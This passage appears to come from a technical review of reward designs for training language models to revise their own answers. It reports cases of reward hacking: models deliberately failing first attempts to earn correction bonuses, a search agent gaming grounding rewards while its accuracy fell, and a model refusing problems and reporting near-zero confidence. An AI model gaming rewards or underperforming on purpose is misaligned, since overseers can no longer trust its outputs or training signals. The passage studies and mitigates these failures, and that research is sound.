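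*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* reports a direct test on three programming models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A baseline called Turn-RL used first attempts sampled in advance and trained only the second attempt, while CoCoS trained both. The table shows the models' accuracy on MBPP with each method.

| Model | Turn-RL: first → final | CoCoS: first → final |
|---|---|---|
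| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.4% → 48.6% | 45.0% → 54.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% → 16.4% | 57.2% → 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 36.4% → 55.4% | 48.2% → 60.4% |

CoCoS had better final accuracy than Turn-RL on all three models. But Turn-RL had the largest net gain, 19.0 points on DeepSeek-Coder, because the first attempts were poor. Net gain is therefore a misleading way to choose between methods.

Turn-RL also shows that first attempts can get worse even when the model has no incentive to fail them. On ODEX, a set of programming problems that the models had not trained on, Qwen's first-attempt accuracy fell from 21.2% before Turn-RL to 10.9% afterward. Its final accuracy was 24.6%. Training only the second attempt apparently made the first one worse because both attempts use the same weights.

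### Smaller bonuses and graded progress

The researchers developed CoCoS after SCoRe failed on small models. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with SCoRe's first stage, the KL penalty on the first attempt grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They think this happened because the model barely distinguished its two attempts. Before training, 93% of its wrong second attempts were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the attempts are so similar, a penalty for changing the first also discourages changes to the second, while the reward encourages them.

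Two tests support this explanation. Qwen did not collapse when the researchers removed the special penalty on the first attempt, or when they first fine-tuned it to write two different answers. Llama-3.2-1B, which left 99% of its wrong answers unchanged, collapsed even without the penalty. The researchers suspect that it solved too few problems to learn from a reward that was almost always zero. SCoRe can work on small models, since Kumar and colleagues used it successfully to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics.

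CoCoS has no separate stages. It uses one reward for the whole trace:

γ*r*₁ + (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

The weight γ sets how much of the first attempt's score the model keeps. Two right attempts earn γ, a corrected error earns 1, and two wrong attempts earn 0. A model that could answer correctly both times therefore gains by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose only if it then corrects the error more than a fraction γ of the time. The researchers tried four values of γ.

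| γ | Reward | Break-even fix rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *r*₂ − *r*₁ | 0 | first attempts often got worse |
| 0.5 | *r*₂ − 0.5*r*₁ | 0.5 | both attempts improved |
| 1 | *r*₂ | 1 | no self-correction |
| 2 | *r*₁ + *r*₂ | 2 | unstable training |

The useful range of γ can be narrow. With γ at 0, the model was rewarded only for the difference between its attempts, and according to the researchers, it often deliberately lowered its first score to increase that difference. With γ at 1, it had no reason to make errors, but it also did not learn to correct them.

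The researchers chose 0.5, which still leaves an incentive to fail first, because a corrected error gets twice the reward of two right answers and every token in both attempts shares that reward. Even so, first attempts improved. Qwen's accuracy on MBPP rose from 9.0% to 45.0%, although much of that rise may only have restored an existing ability, since the model had scored 43.8% with three worked examples in the prompt before an initial round of fine-tuning. Llama improved well beyond its earlier score, from 27.6% with examples to 57.2% after CoCoS.

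The models' low fix rates help explain why the incentive did no visible damage. After training, they fixed between 8% and 25% of their wrong first attempts on MBPP, well below the 50% at which deliberate errors would be worthwhile on average. A deliberate error could still be worthwhile on a problem the model had already mastered, but small models have mastered fewer problems.

CoCoS also replaces the all-or-nothing score with the share of tests that a program passes. A correction that takes a program from passing one test to passing two then earns some reward, even if the program still fails a third. This gives a weak model more to learn from. Compared with all-or-nothing scoring, the partial score raised Qwen's final accuracy from 51.2% to 54.2% on MBPP, from 27.4% to 32.3% on HumanEval and from 25.7% to 28.9% on ODEX.

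Grading progress keeps the incentive to make errors but allows smaller ones. Suppose a program has three tests and γ is 0.5. Passing all three twice earns 0.5. Failing one test and then fixing the error earns 0.67, while failing the same test twice earns 0.33. The model still breaks even if it fixes its errors half the time, but it risks only 0.17 by failing one test, compared with 0.5 by failing all three. A smaller error is also likely to be easier to fix.

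## Correctness gates and penalties for needless revision

A designer can keep a reflection reward but make it harder to game by requiring a correct final answer, penalizing bad revisions, and giving less reward for late or long answers. Each safeguard blocks some kinds of gaming but misses others, and most can also make a model revise too little.

### A search agent whose reward rose as its accuracy fell

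With a *correctness gate*, a model receives the reflection reward only if its final answer is right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a training run that failed because it lacked one. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward that added up five components. The first was an F1 score for word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. The second, a grounding reward, favoured answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three penalised the number of searches, repeated similar queries and malformed search commands.

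The agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties whether or not its answer was right. At step 500, it answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. It was searching only about once per question, which kept the penalties low but was too little for questions that need two or three facts. At step 1,302, responses hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the figures above show that they had diverged by step 1,000.

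Changing the weights would not have helped much, because some mixture of easy points would still have been available without a right answer. Verma changed the formula instead:

gate = F1 × σ(F1)

reward = F1 + gate × (grounding − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It also applies to the penalties, so the model isn't penalized for wasted searches when its answer is completely wrong.

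Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The best versions of the agent beat Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters, on two of six sets of questions, but averaged 5.7 points lower overall. It is unclear how much the gate contributed. In a later comparison, a run without the gate kept training but did worse, so the gate was not the only thing preventing collapse. Verma gives no accuracy figures for this difference. Two evaluations of the same gated model, each with 500 questions per set, also gave different averages, 30.8% and about 23.1%.

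### What a gate lets through

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, compared versions of a gate directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a judge that scored its reasoning from 1 to 5. With a hard gate, a wrong answer earned nothing and a right one earned

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, judge's score / 4)

The model solved 45.65% of the test problems with this gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that still gave wrong answers some reward, and 39.13% with no gate. Without a gate, the judge gave 34.2% of wrong responses a score of at least 3, so the model received a good deal of reward for plausible but wrong reasoning. The differences in accuracy are not very convincing because only 46 problems remained for testing, of which the model solved 21, 19 and 18 respectively.

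Verma prefers a smooth gate to a hard one, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters little for algorithms like GRPO, which don't differentiate the reward. A smooth gate is useful mainly because it gives partial credit to partly right answers. If a checker scores answers only as right or wrong, Verma's gate has just two values, 0 and 0.73, and works like a hard one.

A manufactured error passes any of these gates because it ends in a right answer. In the rewards that Ding and colleagues tested, gating the reflection reward would change only one of the four totals. It would raise the total for changing a right answer to a wrong one from −0.25 to 0, reducing the penalty for that change, and the break-even fix rate would remain 0.75. Deliberate errors are also easiest to repair on problems that the policy always solves, where the gate makes no difference because every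 trace passes it.

A gate affects empty self-checks in a less obvious way. If a model earns a bonus *b* for including a check, but only when its final answer is right, then

real check − empty check = net gain × (1 + *b*)

Without the gate, the difference equals the net gain. With *b* at 0.5, the gate raises the maximum value of a real check from 0.035 to about 0.053 for the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell when it reviewed its answers, the gate raises the advantage of an empty check from 0.112 to 0.168. A gate therefore increases the advantage of whichever kind of check, real or empty, the model's current skill already favours.

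A correctness gate stops a model from earning anything by padding a wrong answer, but the model can still earn more by padding a right one. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to correct their reasoning about images, gives a wrong answer at most 0.10, for its format. A right answer earns 0.35 for format and correctness, and up to 0.86 more if its steps match a reference and its conclusion is consistent. Most of the available reward therefore depends on the steps. If extra text can improve the match, the gate won't discourage it.

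Verma adds that a gate doesn't help when a model almost never answers correctly, because it then gives almost no reward for the behaviour the designer wants to teach. Such a model first needs easier problems, partial credit or examples to imitate.

### Charging for surrender and for stubbornness

A designer can penalize particular revisions instead of withholding a bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng do this in Self-Disagreement, which trains a model to judge arguments against its own answers. The model receives a penalty of 0.5 for giving up a correct first answer. It receives the same penalty when its first and final answers are both wrong and the argument against the first had proposed the correct one.

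The totals below combine these penalties with the rewards described earlier for right answers and correct rulings. They assume a correct ruling, and an incorrect one lowers each total by 0.4.

| First answer | Answer proposed by the challenge | Total if the final answer is right | Total if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right or wrong | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| wrong | right | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| wrong | wrong | 2.4 | 0.4 |

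A wrong first answer can earn as much reward as a right one only if the challenge is also wrong and the model then finds the right answer itself. During training, the challenge contained the right answer for 38% of the questions that the model first got wrong. At that rate, even a model that always judged the challenge correctly and always fixed its errors would average a reward of only 2.02 if it answered wrongly first. A deliberate error on an easy question would probably earn less, because the challenge would be more likely to contain the right answer. The two penalties add little protection against deliberate first errors.

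The penalties make the choice between keeping and changing an answer matter more. Suppose the model's answer and the challenge disagree, and one of them is right. If the model was right, keeping its answer earns 2.4 and giving it up earns 0.5. If the challenge was right, accepting it earns 1.4 and refusing it earns −0.5. The difference is 1.9 in both cases, so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer to which it assigns the higher probability of being right.

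Abbasloo and Cheng also raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2. By the same calculation, the model should then keep its answer only if it is at least 64% sure. The trained model shifted in that direction, keeping correct answers 5.3 points less often and accepting correct challenges 6.5 points more often.

The table shows how Self-Disagreement changed Qwen3-8B. In the first row, the model defended its own first answers against 17 challengers. In the other two rows, it had to defend the same first answers against the same challenges before and after training, on questions from nine benchmarks.

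| Challenger | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 17 challengers | 53.3% → 88.9% | 84.1% → 53.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 30.6% → 78.0% | 97.0% → 73.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 23.8% → 62.6% | 90.6% → 70.4% |

Training raised the model's final accuracy against the 17 challengers from 63.5% to 75.8%, although the model now refused nearly half of the challenges it should have accepted. Accuracy still rose because the untrained model was right and the challenger wrong in 39.9% of cases, compared with only 16.4% for the reverse. At the rates in the first row, the trained model does better only if its own answer is right in more than about 46% of the disagreements where only one side is right. The untrained model would better serve a user who objects only after spotting a real mistake.

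Training did more than make the model less likely to change its answers. Abbasloo and Cheng pushed the untrained model toward its first answer until it changed answers as rarely as the trained one. On the same questions and challenges, the untrained model's final accuracy was still 12.4 points lower than the trained model's against Gemini-3.8-flash and 8.3 points lower against Claude-Haiku-4.5.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) recommends comparing any rule for accepting revisions with keeping every first answer and with accepting every revision. Abbasloo and Cheng made a similar comparison for each challenger. The untrained Qwen model scored up to 17.6 points below the better of always keeping its own answer and always taking the challenger's, while the trained model scored at most 2.6 points below.

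A penalty for abandoning right answers did not produce these gains by itself. In another run, the model trained with such a penalty but reviewed its answers without an opposing argument. When later tested with arguments it had written against its own answers, it abandoned right answers on 15.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% before training and 1.0% after Self-Disagreement. The model apparently needed practice in judging arguments as well as an incentive to judge them correctly.

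Because the challenge was wrong about 60% of the time in training, a model could still earn about 0.24 per question by always ruling against it without reading it. The trained model didn't do this. It judged 41.8% of the challenges to be correct, close to the true share of 39.5%. The reward has no term for length, so it doesn't discourage padding.

### Charging for every revision

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) went further and penalized even successful corrections. Its models write an answer, judge it, and revise it if they judge it wrong. A correct final answer receives a reward of 1. Any revision reduces the reward by 0.1 if it corrects a wrong answer, 0.3 if it leaves the answer wrong, and 0.5 if the first answer was already right.

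| First answer | No revision | Revision ends right | Revision ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| wrong | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A model that deliberately makes an error and then corrects it now scores at most 0.9, compared with 1.0 for answering correctly and stopping. A needless revision loses half a point even when it does no harm, which should also discourage padding a response with repeated rewrites. The penalty does not cover the judgment before a revision, so a model can still approve its answer without really checking it. An earlier training stage discourages this by rewarding accurate judgments.

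The model may stop attempting useful revisions. If its first answer is certain to be wrong, revising raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, since 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3 × 0.75. Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first answers on MATH even after SCoRe training. The required success rate is higher when the first answer might be right. A model that could repair half of its errors would gain by revising only if its first answer had at least a 62.5% chance of being wrong.

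Han and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight benchmarks to 48.0%, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO, and nearly halved the length of a smaller model's answers on MATH-500. Their method also uses special training examples and separate training stages, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalties.

The model's judgments of its own answers show how hard it is to avoid both needless and missed revisions. After the first stage of training, the 7-billion-parameter model judged its mathematics answers correctly 87.1% of the time, up from 56.3%, because it caught more of its errors. But it also rejected more of its right answers, recognizing only 75.6% of them as right, down from 93.0%.

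### Paying less for late answers

Another option is to let the model revise freely but pay less for a right answer that arrives late. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, multiplied the reward by 0.5 for each attempt. A right answer on the first attempt earned 0.5, on the second 0.25, and on the third 0.125. They also subtracted a penalty for repeated answers:

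penalty = λ × (1 − number of different answers / number of attempts)

After training on single attempts, a model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it failed. Training with up to five attempts, which was meant to stop this repetition, raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five tries from 79.7% to 88.5%.

Halving the reward with each attempt reduced the number of attempts by about 10% compared with a constant reward, and the success rate was similar. The share of different answers rose from 80% to more than 90% during training. This increase is weak evidence of better reflection, because a model can also avoid the repetition penalty by guessing something new each time.

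This discount gives a corrected answer half the reward of an immediate right answer, so a model can never gain by failing first, even if it is certain to correct itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed a similar discount in their database experiment, the model's first queries were worse after training than before.

A discount can also cancel the profit that a correction bonus creates. With the rewards that Ding and colleagues used, a corrected error earned 1.0 and two right answers earned 0.75. If a correction on the second attempt earned only 70% of its normal reward, it would be worth 0.70. In the earlier group of four traces, where one makes a slip and repairs it while three are right at once, the advantages would reverse:

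| Trace | Advantage without discount | Advantage with discount |
|---|---|---|
| slips, then repairs | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| right at once | −0.58 | +0.58 |

The discount takes back the bonus, so offering a smaller bonus would do much the same. As a side effect, the update makes the repair less likely along with the slip. If one of the three other traces had ended in a wrong answer, the repaired trace would again have a positive advantage, of about +0.47. The discount therefore discourages honest repairs mainly on problems the model already solves.

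The better a model's revisions are, the more the reward for a corrected answer can be discounted before reviewing lowers the expected reward. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed 5.8% of its MATH answers from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong. If an answer that is right from the start earns a reward of 1 and a corrected answer earns a fraction δ of that, reviewing an answer changes the expected reward by 0.058δ − 0.014.

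| δ | Value of a review | Value if each review also costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.044 | +0.024 |
| 0.95 | +0.041 | +0.021 |
| 0.5 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| 0.2 | −0.002 | −0.022 |

When there is no correction bonus, a discount of 5% is enough to make a deliberate error reduce the model's reward, and it hardly affects the value of a review. At 0.5, a penalty of just 0.02 means the model would get more reward by repeating its first answer than by reviewing it, as in behaviour collapse. Liu and colleagues did not test this risk. Their program flagged every wrong answer to the model and stopped as soon as one was right, so the model never had to decide whether to revise and could not spoil a right answer.

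### Charging by the token

A length penalty is the most direct way to discourage empty checks and padding, since both add tokens. It works poorly against manufactured errors, which can be very short. If failing first adds 0.25 to the reward and the correction takes 50 tokens, the penalty has to exceed 0.005 per token to make failing first a net loss.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B gave shorter and less accurate answers when trained with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Within 50 training steps, its average response to grade-school mathematics problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss in accuracy.

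One remedy is to penalize length only in correct answers, so that a short wrong answer gets no reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) finds that even this often lowers performance, partly because the penalty isn't adjusted for the difficulty of the problem. Hard problems need longer reasoning, so a uniform penalty falls most heavily on correct answers to hard problems.

Other methods base the penalty on how often the model solves the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on right answers by a power of the solve rate. With a power of 1, a right answer to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the full penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalizes only responses that exceed a typical safe length on problems the model has mastered. It counts the entire response so that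 the model can't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the final answer.

These designs apply pressure where checking is least useful and where padding and deliberate errors are easiest. But the Apriel-Reasoner penalty begins only near the maximum length, and the other method does not affect shorter responses, so a model could make an error and quickly correct it without triggering either.

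Rewarding a particular length creates new problems. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that suggests search queries, notes that a model can reach a target length by repeating itself. It also found that a constant length penalty with no check on quality eventually removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to do without it. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that direct length rewards can make responses longer or trap the model in repetitive loops. It also found that length mattered mainly on questions the model solved only some of the time, and that accuracy was highest near the average length of the model's right answers.

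A more targeted approach is to penalize unhelpful reflection rather than length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more repeated calculations and self-contradictions in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length. It proposes discouraging reflection that leads to wrong answers while preserving reflection that corrects errors. This is only a correlation, since a model that can't solve a problem may both repeat itself and fail. The rule would also treat a manufactured error as useful reflection, because the model ends by correcting it.

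*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows how much a tight length limit can reduce useful checking. Lee challenged several models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly after the challenge. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee limited the replies directly rather than training the model with a length penalty, but a model that had learned to answer in 96 tokens would have just as little room to find its mistakes.

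## Withholding credit from the first attempt

*Credit masking* keeps the rewards the same but changes which tokens they reinforce. The training program scores the whole trace but excludes some tokens from the update, normally those of the first attempt. A model can still get a higher reward by making an error and fixing it, but training no longer makes the error more likely.

In the earlier group of four traces that all ended right, masking the first attempts has this effect:

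| Trace | Advantage of first attempt's tokens | Advantage of second attempt's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| slips, then repairs | +1.73 → 0 | +1.73 |
| right at once (three traces) | −0.58 → 0 | −0.58 |

A mistake in the first attempt no longer gets any credit. Second attempts that kept a right answer still have a negative advantage, because GRPO compares them with attempts that fixed a wrong one, which could earn more. This applies to anything the model writes after a right first answer, so it roughly cancels out over many samples, but it makes training noisier.

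### Octopus

Ding and colleagues' model boxed the wrong letter after a sound derivation. Their remedy, Octopus, is built around a mask and also addresses the shortage of corrections for the model to learn from.

For each question, the model writes eight traces, each with a first response, a marker and a second response. The training program can join any first response to any second, which gives 64 combinations. Suppose three of the eight traces are right both times and five are wrong both times. None contains a correction, but joining the five wrong first responses to the three right second ones produces 15 corrections. Octopus keeps the eight original traces and adds eight combinations, chosen so that half of the sixteen traces end with a right response. In this example, it would add five corrections and three traces that end with a wrong response.

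This only works if each second response makes sense on its own. When prompted to correct themselves, models often continued or partly revised the first response, so Ding and colleagues began with the fine-tuning described earlier. They also tried letting first and second responses swap places, but training collapsed.

A recombined second response cannot discuss the mistake in the first response it is paired with, because the model wrote it after a different one. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to solve the problem again rather than to find the mistake. The finished model can sometimes do both. In the chart question where it had treated 4.1% as not above 4, the model counted that year in its second response and said it had missed it the first time.

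Recombination makes the mask more important because it puts wrong first responses into high-scoring traces that the model would rarely have written. Without the mask, training would reinforce those errors.

In stage one, only the second response's tokens enter the update. A KL penalty keeps the first response close to the reference model's, much as in SCoRe's first stage. The reward is the one the model had learned to exploit, now weighted 0.9, plus 0.1 for correct format. Correcting an error still earns 1.0 and keeping a right answer earns 0.775, so the break-even fix rate is still 0.75. During this stage, the second responses gradually became more accurate than the first.

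Stage two removes the KL penalty and trains the first response too, but only if both responses are right or both are wrong.

| Transition | Trained in stage one | Trained in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| right-to-right | second response | both |
| wrong-to-wrong | second response | both |
| wrong-to-right | second response | second response |
| right-to-wrong | second response | second response |

This rule never reinforces an error that the model went on to correct, but it can still discourage right first answers. Ding and colleagues describe no change to the reward in stage two. If it stays the same, the three right first answers in the group of four again have an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes those answers less likely, which makes wrong ones more likely. Recombination usually prevents this. When half the traces end wrong, the mean reward is at most 0.55, so a right answer that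 the model keeps has a positive advantage. But if all eight second responses are right, which happens mostly on easy questions, every combination ends right and the problem returns.

### Which Octopus results bear on gaming

Octopus raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 62.2 to 71.7. Ordinary GSPO with sixteen traces per question reached 70.7, and each training step took longer because the model had to write all sixteen. Ding and colleagues also tested versions of Octopus with parts removed.

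| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| full method | 71.7 |
| no stage one | 69.8 |
| combinations chosen at random | 68.6 |
| no recombination | 67.4 |
| fine-tuning only | 63.4 |

None of these reinforcement-learning runs removes the mask altogether. The version without stage one still includes stage two, which masks the first response whenever the two responses differ in correctness. Its lower score suggests that it helps to learn correction first, but doesn't show what the mask prevents.

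The version without recombination is more informative about gaming, although Ding and colleagues ran it for another purpose. It used the same payoffs for the four transitions as the run that the model hacked, which also had no recombination. It differs mainly in the mask and the KL penalty. The hacked run damaged the model's reasoning, while this one finished 5.2 points above the original model.

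The comparison suggests that the mask and the penalty together prevented the damage, but it can't separate their effects. Ding and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using a validation set, which could hide a later collapse, and they don't report first-response accuracy for this version.

### Random masks and stored mistakes

Tang and colleagues use a weaker mask in VRRL, their method for training models on the pointing and maze tasks described earlier. After each proposal, the model either revises it or stops.

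For a trace with *T* turns, the training program picks a turn *k* at random and trains only on that turn and later ones:

gradient estimate = sum from *t* = *k* to *T* of (advantage × ∇ log π(turn *t* | everything before it))

Here π is the policy, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change its weights to make a turn more likely. The update includes turn *t* when *k* ≤ *t*, which happens with probability *t*/*T*, so it always includes the last turn but includes the first only 1/*T* of the time.

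Random masking therefore slows the reinforcement of a manufactured error but does not stop it. In the group of four, the error and its repair take three turns and a right answer takes two, counting the decision to stop. On average, the error's credit falls from +1.73 to +0.58 and the credit for each right first answer changes from −0.58 to −0.29, so training still favours the error.

VRRL also restarts the model from stored mistakes. When a trace ends with a wrong answer, the program removes the decision to stop and stores what came before it. About a third of training samples start from a stored trace. The model writes eight continuations, and the mask covers the entire stored trace, so only the new turns enter the update. The store holds 500 traces and drops the oldest first, which keeps the mistakes close to those the model currently makes. About 30% of the stored traces end in a right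 answer, so that the model also practises stopping.

The reward is a further safeguard because it is the larger of two scores, one for a right answer and one for improvement. On the pointing tasks, a right answer earns 1 and improvement earns at most 1, so correcting an error earns no more than answering correctly the first time.

A model that expects to miss the target can still gain from a bad first guess. Tang and colleagues measure how close a guess is with

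closeness = ½ × (exp(−*d*²/80²) + exp(−*d*²/200²))

where *d* is the distance from the target in pixels. A wrong final guess earns 0.1 plus 0.9 times the improvement. Suppose the model finishes 60 pixels away, outside the 40-pixel limit for a right answer. If improvement means the change in closeness from the first guess to the last, starting 80 pixels away earns 0.22 and starting 600 pixels away earns 0.77. Tang and colleagues don't report models exploiting this. They reward improvement because rewarding only the final distance made first guesses better and ended revision.

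On the mazes, improvement can raise the reward above that for an immediately correct path. A right final path earns the larger of 1 and

0.1 + 0.9*r* + 0.2*r* − 0.05*T*

where *r* is the improvement in progress and *T* is the number of turns. Progress is the share of the path that is right before its first wrong step, so a path with a wrong first move scores 0. Correcting it gives an *r* of 1, and with three turns the reward is 1.05. A model could therefore gain by changing the first move of a path it knows and then restoring it, provided that it succeeds more than about 95% of the time.

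Tang and colleagues lowered the bonus for their stronger maze model to prevent reward hacking, but they also lowered the penalty per turn. The same formula would give the deliberate error a reward of 1.07 under these settings.

The maze results don't clearly show this happening. On mazes of the sizes used in training, the 3-billion-parameter model's final accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.9%, but its first-path accuracy (final accuracy minus the gain from revision) fell from 81.1% to 77.9%, as we would expect from the incentive. But the 4-billion-parameter model had a slightly larger incentive, and its first-path accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.0%.

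The next table shows the smaller model's accuracy on tasks unlike those used in training, with different parts of VRRL added to GRPO.

| Added to GRPO | Pointing | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| random masking | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| restarts | 42.6% | 27.6% |
| random masking and restarts | 43.4% | 32.8% |
| improvement reward | 42.7% | 30.8% |
| all three | 45.7% | 39.2% |

With restarts alone, the model mostly stopped after one proposal, so practice at recovering from mistakes was not enough to keep it revising. The run with only the improvement reward comes closest to testing for gaming, because nothing masked the first turn. Its accuracy rose on both tasks, but Tang and colleagues don't say how its first proposals changed.

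More practice at recovery can leave a model with weaker first attempts. On larger mazes, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.2% accuracy with VRRL, but 23.0 points of that came from revision. Its first paths were therefore right 29.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% after GRPO with an outcome reward.

### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* gives credit only to the reflection between the two attempts. The researchers trained each model on questions it had failed before training began, so it had no opportunity to plant mistakes to correct later.

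First attempts nevertheless improved a great deal. The table shows results on Countdown, a task in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

| Model | First try: before → after | Second try: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% → 34.9% | 10.2% → 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% → 8.8% | 4.6% → 17.8% |

The researchers suspect that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. The models may also have begun solving the problem in their reflections, so that rewarding the reflections trained problem-solving too. In either case, training changed the models' first attempts even though the update left them out.

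*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of mask with ordinary training. After every five rounds of GRPO, the model received questions with its own earlier wrong solutions, analysed the errors and wrote a corrected solution. If the correction was right, only the analysis tokens received credit. During training, the share of these earlier errors that the model fixed rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 15.2% to 31.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

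The models averaged 64.8% and 77.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. Giving credit to the corrected solution as well lowered these scores by 1.4 and 1.7 points. This comparison shows that a narrower reward need not reduce accuracy. It doesn't test for manufactured errors, because the wrong solution was part of the prompt in both versions and never received credit.

Ordinary practice at solving problems may still be necessary. When Li and colleagues trained the same models with *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, the models averaged 61.6% and 75.6%, about a percentage point lower than with plain GRPO.

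### A separate advantage for each attempt

A training program can also give each attempt credit for its own result. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) divide a trace into blocks, score each separately, and apply each block's advantage only to its own tokens.

In a two-attempt mathematics test, the first attempt earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second earns 1 if right, 0.1 if wrong but different from the first, and 0 if it repeats a wrong answer. A model that deliberately gets the first attempt wrong loses that attempt's whole reward, and the second attempt's reward can't make up for it.

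Even with separate rewards, comparing all second attempts with one another is unfair, since some follow a right answer and others a wrong one. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare each second attempt only with others whose first attempts had the same result. In the group of four, the one repair has no counterpart, and the three second attempts that followed right answers earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. This removes the −0.58 that masking alone left on those three. But the model also learns nothing from the repair, so the method needs enough right and wrong first attempts in each group.

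*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, avoids the unfair comparison in another way. At the start of its reinforcement learning, the model writes one first version for each chart and then several revisions of it. Each revision's reward includes a bonus if it beats the first version. The revisions all share that first version as context, and it gets no credit, so the bonus can't directly encourage the model to write a worse one.

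Pavlenko and colleagues trained a single 3-billion-parameter model on the two-attempt task. Its second attempts were better than its first, but the team ran no comparison with a shared reward and doesn't report how the first attempts changed during training.

Their main experiment is better evidence that separate credit can prevent deliberate failure. The model solved a mathematics problem and then estimated the probability that its answer was right. With one combined reward, it earned 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to whichever outcome occurred. It learned to say that it couldn't solve the problem and to report a confidence of 0.001.

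This resembles a manufactured error, because failing at the first task makes the second one easy. A refusal with near-zero confidence earns almost 0. If the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem and says so, an attempt earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. By this formula, refusing earns more than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than about 65% of the time.

When Pavlenko and colleagues gave the answer and the confidence separate advantages, they saw no sign of this behaviour, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% on MATH-500. The answer tokens received credit only for a right answer, so they no longer gained from a refusal. A combined reward can also work if it subtracts the squared error of the stated probability. An honest attempt with a chance *p* of success then earns *p*² on average, which is never less than the 0 for refusing.

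A method can assign credit to each attempt and still count later rewards toward it. *Learning to Correct* (2026) trains models that can try a problem several times, with a checker reporting after each try whether it was right. The goal is to be right at least once, so a wrong attempt is worth the probability that a later one succeeds. If that probability is 0.9, being right immediately is worth only 0.1 more than failing. The model never gains by failing, but the incentive to get the first attempt right shrinks as the model gets better at recovering.

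### Shared weights and outside errors

The same weights produce both attempts, so training only the second can improve the first, as on Countdown, or damage it, as in the Turn-RL programming experiment. A KL penalty on the first attempt limits such changes. *SC-Captioner* (2025) uses one while training a model to improve its image captions. The reward trains only the second caption, and the penalty preserves the model's ability to write the first. The penalty limits improvements too, so Octopus removes it in stage two. Han and colleagues reverse the order of the stages, training the first answer and the model's judgment of it before training only the revised answer.

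Masked training also works best when the errors resemble the model's own. Octopus takes both responses from the current model, so only the pairing is artificial. VRRL and ScRPO collect mistakes during training. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* uses errors collected before training. These could become outdated, as happened when Kumar and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of corrections.

Training a model on its old errors can still help it correct new ones. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B originally fixed about 4.5% of its wrong first answers, but after training on its old failures, it fixed 15.5% of its new errors.

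### Mistakes that pay off in a later round

Masking blocks credit within one trace, but repeated rounds of training might still favour planted mistakes. The post that described Ryan's essays makes this argument about chatbots. It is a conjecture, and the post offers no experiment to support it.

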